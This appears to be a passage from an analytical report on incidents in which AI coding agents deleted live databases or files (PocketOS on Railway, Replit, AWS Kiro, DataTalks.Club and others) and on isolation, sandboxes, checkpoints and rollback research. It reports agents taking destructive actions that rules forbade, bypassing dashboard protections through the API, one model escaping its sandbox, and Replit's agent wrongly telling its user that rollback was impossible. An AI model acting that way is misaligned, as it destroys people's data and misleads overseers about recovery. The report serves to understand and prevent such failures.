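Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token made it too easy to choose full access. Railway should know what it offered, so Crane was probably wrong that nothing narrower existed. But the levels Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for the web addresses of its live services, even one restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the live volume, so Crane's complaint that tokens weren't limited by operation seems fair. In the thread *Any changes to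 protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway customer, sungkhum, asked what the company would change, and someone replied that scoped keys would be nice.

Railway's API now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, so that a user can cancel the deletion. The dashboard already had this delay, but the API used to delete volumes immediately. Railway has also added a delay for deleting backups. Delaying deletion is probably the most valuable change, because it protects the data whichever token the agent finds. Railway also promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

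An agent can misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab overstates the safety of the new connection for agents by writing that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent also bypassed the protections in Railway's dashboard by using the API directly, and a safer connection wouldn't have prevented that while the old token was still on the disk.

Cursor's response is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that ABC News asked both companies for comment. It also describes a Railway post of 28 April as sharing new guardrails that Cursor uses, but the post covers only Railway's own changes. None of these accounts reports a change that Cursor made.

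### The rules and the "confession"

According to Crane, the project's rules and Cursor's standing instructions both prohibited what the agent did. Given the experiments on written rules, it is not very surprising that they failed to stop it. The wording was also narrower than Crane suggests. One of the rules bans destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A careful person would have understood that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, but an enforced block that matched its wording would have allowed it.

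After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed the principles it had violated. Crane presented this as a confession "on the record", as did much of the press coverage.

A language model answers questions about its past actions as it answers any others, by producing words that fit the text in front of it. Here that text probably included the rules, the commands and Crane's question, so the reply can be accurate about what happened. An investigator could check some of it against the trajectory, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But the agent's statement that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging is an explanation written afterwards, which may be correct or may just be the most plausible thing to write at that point. Reasoning that the model wrote before the command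 would be somewhat better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include any.

Replit's coding agent produced a similar apology in July 2025, calling its action a "catastrophic failure on my part". *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

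The PocketOS agent admitted the deletion when asked, but it is also unclear from Crane's account whether the agent had already reported it. Even an immediate and complete deviation report would have reached PocketOS after the volume was gone.

### Live databases in the place of test ones

In two cases from July 2026, the agent appears to have treated a live database as a disposable one.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) concerns a personal project whose developer had given Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, access to the live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent was repairing the database's schema with Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's layout in step with the code. To compare two layouts, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it can wipe. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for this purpose, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The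 developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

This account is second-hand and short on detail. The entry dates the incident to 28 July, but one of the three reports it cites gives early August. Two of the reports appear to retell the developer's own Reddit post, so they add little confirmation. The entry doesn't record whether the agent reported the loss or whether a permission prompt appeared.

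In the other case, described in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the developer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The project's test database setting contained the address of the live database, so when the agent ran the project's tests, their clean-up step emptied the live users table and the tables linked to it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a screenshot shows the model's statement that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". The statement disclosed the error, but it's unclear whether Lemos had to ask for it.

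A colleague who ran the same tests with the same setting would probably have emptied the same tables. The agent contributed to the loss by running them without checking where they pointed. Approval might not have helped, because a prompt to run the test suite looks harmless. OpenAI notes a related problem in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can hide destructive commands. It also describes training the model to avoid actions that destroy data. If OpenAI kept that training for GPT-5.6, it wasn't enough to prevent this case.

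Separate accounts would have protected both databases, provided the account on the developer's machine lacked permission to drop or empty live tables. A team could also set its tests to stop before running unless the database contains a marker that exists only in the test copy. This would be more reliable than trusting the name of a setting, since the setting was wrong in the Lemos case.

### The AWS outage and Amazon's reply

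In the third type of case, an agent inherited an employee's permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

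Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes the company saying that the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

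The two accounts disagree mainly about which cause deserves the blame. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved or that it deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a specific duration. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but the agent may still have mattered, because a human engineer might not have chosen deletion as the way to make the change. Neither account says whether the agent told anyone what it was about to do.

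The Financial Times and Amazon gave conflicting accounts of a second incident. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged the incident and said it affected no customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then wrote in its post that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The second incident therefore seems to have happened, but outside AWS.

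After the December outage, Amazon required peer review for production access. In March 2026, after further outages, it began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. Peer review puts a person between the agent and the live system, but it doesn't narrow an overly broad role. A narrower role would have limited the damage even if a reviewer had approved the change.

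### Which controls failed

| Case | Production credentials | Approval before the action | Saved copy | Disclosure by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Isolation failed: a token for the whole account was on the machine | None at Railway; unknown in Cursor | Present but hard to reach; Railway recovered the data | Admitted when asked |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No isolation: the developer granted live access | Not reported | Not reported; most content recovered or rebuilt | Not reported |
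| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Isolation failed: the test setting held the live address | Not reported | Not reported | Admitted; unclear whether asked |
| AWS, December 2025 | Isolation failed: the role was broader than intended | Kiro asks by default; no second approver | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the accounts mentions a monitor watching the session or a user who had asked for a deviation report, so they don't test either control. They do show that a team can intend to separate its systems and still leave a live credential where the agent can use it, since only the developer in the Claude Opus 5 case is known to have deliberately given the agent live access.

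### Evidence that isolation works

All four rows involve live access, but that can't show how much isolation reduces the risk. Deleting a live database always involves some form of live access, so the rows would have this in common whether deletions were rare or common.

Successful isolation also leaves almost no public trace. If the PocketOS agent had found only a token for the staging environment, Railway would have rejected the request and returned an error message. Teams could collect this evidence by logging every request from an agent's account that the live system rejects. Crane's post lists several earlier complaints about Cursor, but Crane is a party to the dispute, so the list is useful mainly for finding cases to investigate.

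The closest evidence from a developer is OpenAI's July 2026 investigation of what it called a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that this happened most often when Codex had full access and ran without a sandbox or Auto-review. In those cases, the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considered such deletions extremely rare and was adding safeguards.

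This fits the claim that sandboxes prevent damage, but it doesn't measure how much. Let *p* be the share of deletion reports that came from full-access sessions and *q* the share of all sessions that had full access. Then

risk with full access ÷ risk without it = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

OpenAI's statement does not include the share of reports that came from full-access sessions or the share of all sessions that had full access. Both are needed to compare the risk with and without full access. For example, if 80% of the reports came from full-access sessions, the risk would be 12 times as high with full access if 25% of all sessions had it, but the same if 80% did.

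The argument from how a sandbox works is stronger. If the operating system allows writing only in the project folder, a command to delete the home folder fails, whatever mistake led to it. Dhuri's filter worked in the same way. A sandbox protects only what it covers, so one limited to files would not have saved PocketOS, because the deletion happened on Railway's servers. Sandboxes can also have faults, since OpenAI's long-horizon model got past its sandbox in one task.

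### What isolation costs

A team that isolates its agents has to build a second system and keep it similar to the live one. If the test copy of an orders table is out of date, code can pass every test and still fail on release. Copies of real customer records are realistic test data but expose those records to the agent, while invented records may lack the unusual cases that cause faults. Short-lived tokens interrupt long sessions when they expire, and a credential broker is another program to maintain and secure. There seem to be no public figures for how many hours this work takes. It may take an afternoon for a company with one database and months for a company with hundreds of connected services.

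The lost capability is easier to estimate. In OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review, 7.2% of actions needed something outside the sandbox. This seems a small price, but sessions contain many actions. If each had the same independent chance of needing outside access, the share of 50-action sessions affected would be

1 − (1 − 0.072)^50 ≈ 98%

The true share is probably lower, because such requests tend to cluster in certain sessions. Still, a sandbox with no way to request an exception would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, and users who find it annoying may switch to full access. This is a practical reason to combine a sandbox with approval for actions that cross its boundary.

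Some work requires access to the live system, such as releasing code or diagnosing a fault that appears only in real orders. The shop's owner could let the agent read a few relevant records, with personal details removed, through an account that expires that evening. Releases could go through a separate program that accepts only code a person has approved. The agent would then not need a password that can delete the orders table. These arrangements take more effort than leaving the developer's own login on the machine, which is probably why so many machines still have one.

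## Recovery by checkpoint, rollback and backup

Some work needs access to live systems, and an agent without that access can still wreck the files on a developer's machine. If the agent does damage in either place, the owner depends on a saved copy that the agent could not also destroy.

### What each layer restores

Teams can save earlier states at several levels, from a single edited file up to a whole database.

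| Layer | What it restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version-control commit | The project's tracked files as they stood at the commit | Uncommitted work, files the project excludes from version control, and databases |
| Separate working copy | Nothing needs restoring: the agent edits its own copy of the files, which the user can delete | Anything the agent does outside that copy |
| The coding tool's checkpoints | Files the agent changed with the tool's editor | In several tools, anything a shell command changed |
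| Container or machine snapshot | Every file on that disk, including installed packages | Anything on another server |
| Point-in-time recovery | A database as it stood at a chosen moment | Everything customers did after that moment |
| Delayed deletion | A deleted item, until the delay runs out | Data that someone altered rather than deleted |
| Off-site backup | Whatever it copied, even after the loss of the main machine or account | Changes since the last copy |

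Point-in-time recovery uses a full copy of the database and a log of every later change. The database service loads the copy and replays the log up to the moment the owner picks.

The third row is the most likely to surprise people. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each prompt from the user, so if an agent works for hours on one prompt, there is no checkpoint between the start and the end. According to Anthropic, the checkpoints don't track files that shell commands modify. They usually omit edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), by the user and by other sessions. A rewind also skips files that are links to other files and shows a warning. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same gap for shell commands in another coding tool.

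A rewind can therefore leave a project in a state that never existed, with old source files next to newly installed packages. In the payment example, a rewind removes the replacement library if the agent wrote it with the editor, but not if the agent created it with a shell command. Anthropic recommends using version control as well, which would show the leftover file.

Replit's documentation describes broader checkpoints that include installed packages, settings and database contents. These can restore what narrower checkpoints leave out, but restoring the database also discards any good data added after the checkpoint.

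### Actions that cannot be rolled back

Restoring a checkpoint or backup cannot recall an email, make people forget a password that the agent published, or take back money from another company's account. The owner can instead take a compensating action, which offsets the effect of the earlier one. A refund compensates for a wrong charge, although the customer has already seen the charge and the payment provider may keep a fee. Replacing a published password stops anyone from using the old one again, but it cannot make the information they read in the meantime secret again.

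*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that books a holiday. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the confirmation email. The paper sorts actions by whether a later action can undo them and whether the harness can delay them. An email is irreversible but easy to delay, so it makes sense to control it before it is sent.

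Rollback can add to the damage. If the harness restores an agent to a point before it paid a bill, the agent loses its record of the payment and may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an outside action would run exactly once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the conditions for a safe retry: evidence that the first attempt never ran, an action that does no harm when repeated, or a way to discard duplicates.

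Little research covers how to undo an agent's outside effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found rollback mechanisms of any kind in 27 of the 435 works it covered. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own stored facts, and the survey describes undoing outside effects as rarer still.

In the payment example, the owner can easily revert the home-made library before release. After release, reverting it doesn't refund customers whose charges it has already processed.

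The extra column in the orders table is harder. The owner first has to remove the code that writes to it, or the checkout will fail, and then export the payment statuses before dropping it. Point-in-time recovery would remove the column too, but it would take every later order with it. If the shop receives *r* orders a day and the owner finds the column after *t* days, restoring the live database over itself loses

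*r* × *t*

orders. With 200 orders a day and a week's delay, that is 1,400 orders. The safer course is to restore the old state into a second database, compare the two, and copy across only what is needed.

### The Replit case

The Replit deletion of July 2025 is a rare case in which the agent was wrong about recovery. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent and posting about it as he went. During a code freeze, the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only a written rule, since nothing outside the agent stopped the command.

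In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin says the agent then told him that a database rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He later found that "the rollback did work". Nolan reports in Fortune that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which probably means he ran the rollback himself.

It is unknown whether the agent made up the claim that the deletion could not be reversed or lacked the right information. Either way, an owner who believed it might have started rebuilding the records by hand, or overwritten a copy that was still good. Analytics India Magazine repeated the claim in its report. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future. The hosting service's own list of backups is a better source than the agent's statement.

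Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which The Stack quotes him as saying would "prevent this categorically". He also said staging environments were on the way and pointed to backups that could restore a whole project with one click. Other changes were a planning-only mode, improvements to rollback, and a requirement that the agent have access to Replit's internal documentation. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

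Separating the databases matters most because it works regardless of what the agent believes. Access to documentation addresses the false statement about rollback only if the agent looks up the answer. This account comes from the company's announcements in the days after the incident, which don't establish how well the changes worked.

### DataTalks.Club and the lost snapshots

Lemkin's backup survived the deletion. In the DataTalks.Club case, which became public in March 2026, a single operation deleted both the database and its snapshots.

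Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses, on Amazon's cloud. He manages the site's infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases to match a written description. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that he was moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to the same cloud. Claude had advised him against sharing infrastructure between the two sites, but he went ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

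Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that it could safely remove. Terraform normally prints a plan of what it will create and destroy, then applies it. In a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion, Grigorev admits that he let Claude Code run both steps without reviewing the plan himself. The command destroyed the network, the services and a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Grigorev wrote on X that "Automated snapshots were gone too," as quoted in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*.

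Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, so Amazon must still have held a copy that Grigorev couldn't reach. He was fortunate, because a customer can't base a recovery plan on a copy it doesn't control. The 10% in his title is probably the price of the support plan. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, reports that he lost the data but omits the restoration. A count of permanent losses based on such incident databases would wrongly include this one.

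Grigorev takes responsibility for the failure. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with the incident-management company Rootly, he discusses the safeguards he favours for a small project and argues that access boundaries matter more than blocking every dangerous command. The case supports him, because the command was an ordinary Terraform command and blocking it would also have stopped legitimate work. A boundary around the snapshots would have helped most, because if the account that runs Terraform can't delete the backups, a mistaken plan can destroy only the data added since the last backup.

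### The report of 48,000 deleted files

A report from September 2026 describes the same weakness on a single computer, but nobody appears to have confirmed it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a second TechRadar article and a later Infobae article all rely on the same source, a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted.

According to the post, a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data. Ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project without touching the working files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Some 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted,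 but 48,218 were live work.

It also deleted the stored file contents in the project's Git repository, which was on the same machine, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not recover their contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local repository is not an independent backup. Claude Code's own checkpoints probably would not have helped, because they do not track changes made by shell commands, and a deletion of that size and speed almost certainly ran as one.

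The account is plausible, and the mechanism is well known to Windows users. If it is accurate, the agent's disclosure was exemplary, because it told the developer to stop and read, and said that it had broken something. But there was no remote copy to restore the work from. PocketOS's backups had a similar weakness because they were stored with the live data.

### Experiments on undo

Incidents show which copies survived, while experiments can test whether undo improves an agent's work. The clearest comparison comes from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, who built a group of agents to repair faults in cloud services. Before each attempt, the system records the current state. The repairing agent then runs at most 20 commands, and the system scores how unhealthy the service is:

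μ = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

Here *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. If μ has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands in order, and the repairing agent can try something else. Otherwise, the changes stay.

| Version of the system | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time | Average cost |
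|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| No retry | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair often leaves the service in a worse state, which makes the next repair harder. The gap is large, but it was measured on 13 problems with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A stronger model that gets more repairs right on the first attempt would need undo less. On a second set of 18 problems, the system solved nine, but in eight cases it did so by restarting the affected parts, which cleared the planted fault. A real misconfiguration would usually persist after a restart.

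The design depends on being able to undo every action. The system blocks destructive commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Coding tools could easily do the same. If the clean-up in the Reddit story had moved the files to another disk, the developer could have moved them back.

However, a health score is the wrong trigger for rolling back an undisclosed substitution. The home-made payment library doesn't set off an alert or break a service guarantee, so μ doesn't rise and the system keeps the change.

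The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) has a simpler form of the same limitation. It copies the project before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. In tests on a 250-megabyte project, it rolled back all 20 failed commands. But it deletes the copy if the command finishes without an error. If an agent wrote the wrong library and no command failed, the owner would have no copy to restore.

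The paper gives the overhead as 14.5%, which doesn't match its timings. An installation that took 4.69 seconds without protection took 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Copying the whole project accounts for most of the delay, and a file system with built-in snapshots would probably be faster.

Neither system deals with messages that have already been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this case with an agent workflow that sends emails and web notifications. In 500 trials, a fault such as a failed tool or a timeout should have cancelled the message, and they counted how often it was sent anyway.

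| Method | Wrong messages sent (of 500) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Hold the message until the whole task succeeds | 0 |
| Hold, but with the message wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Every correctly run method also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so holding messages did not block legitimate work. The percentages mean little outside the experiment, because a workplace with a different mix of failures would see different rates. The experiment ran 100 trials of each of five kinds of failure, and compensation leaked in four of the five while checkpoints leaked in two. The ranking is more informative than the percentages. The last row shows that holding works only if someone has labelled the action correctly.

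For recovery alone, ordinary checkpoints did about as well as the more elaborate system. In a customer-service benchmark where tool calls were made to fail 30% of the time, the system completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 16. The other methods completed 7% or less. A team whose agents only edit files and test databases may therefore gain little from the more elaborate system. Teams have more reason to hold actions back when those actions include sending messages or moving money.

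Holding actions also has limits. It covers only actions sent through the holding mechanism, so it misses direct requests to outside services. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and the system can then only report what happened.

*Cordon* (2026) proposes a similar system that checks a task's combined effects before releasing any of them, which would be a natural point to check for departures. In the payment example, the harness could hold the schema change and the release until the owner had compared the diff with the approved list. None of these experiments tested such a check.

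### When the discovery comes late

Rollback requires a surviving copy and someone who knows it is needed. The developer in the Reddit story learned of the damage at once but had no copy. The shop's owner has the code in version control and perhaps a database backup, but has read only the word "Done" and so doesn't know that anything needs restoring.

Copies also expire. If a service keeps them for a time *k* and the owner learns of the departure after a time *t*, the copy is useful only when

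*t* ≤ *k*

Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, which is ample time to notice a missing database but doesn't help with a substitution that surfaces a week later. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after it last saved one. A developer who sends 40 prompts a day in one session would start losing the oldest checkpoints after two and a half days.

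Even while the copy exists, later work makes it harder to use. If another agent adds refunds to the shop the next day and builds them on the home-made library, reverting the first commit breaks the refunds, and restoring the whole project to the earlier checkpoint deletes them. After a month, replacing the library may be a separate project, and the owner might reasonably decide to keep it and pay a specialist to review it. If a monitor flags the library within half an hour, there is far less to undo.

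When the owner rolls back, Claude Code can restore the code, the conversation or both. If the owner restores only the code, the conversation still describes the payments as finished. If the owner restores both, the agent has no record that the library failed to install, so it may well try to install it again and write the same replacement when that fails. *AgentRewind* (2026) proposes restoring both and giving the agent a memory of the earlier attempts. An owner can do much the same manually by restoring both and starting the next prompt with the installation error and an instruction to stop if it recurs.

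To make departures easier to undo when they are discovered late, the harness could save a named checkpoint when the owner approves the list of instructions, and another each time the agent logs a departure. Each entry in the deviation report could then point to the state just before the departure. The harness should keep these checkpoints until someone has compared the diff with the list, because a fixed limit such as 30 days can run out before anyone has looked.
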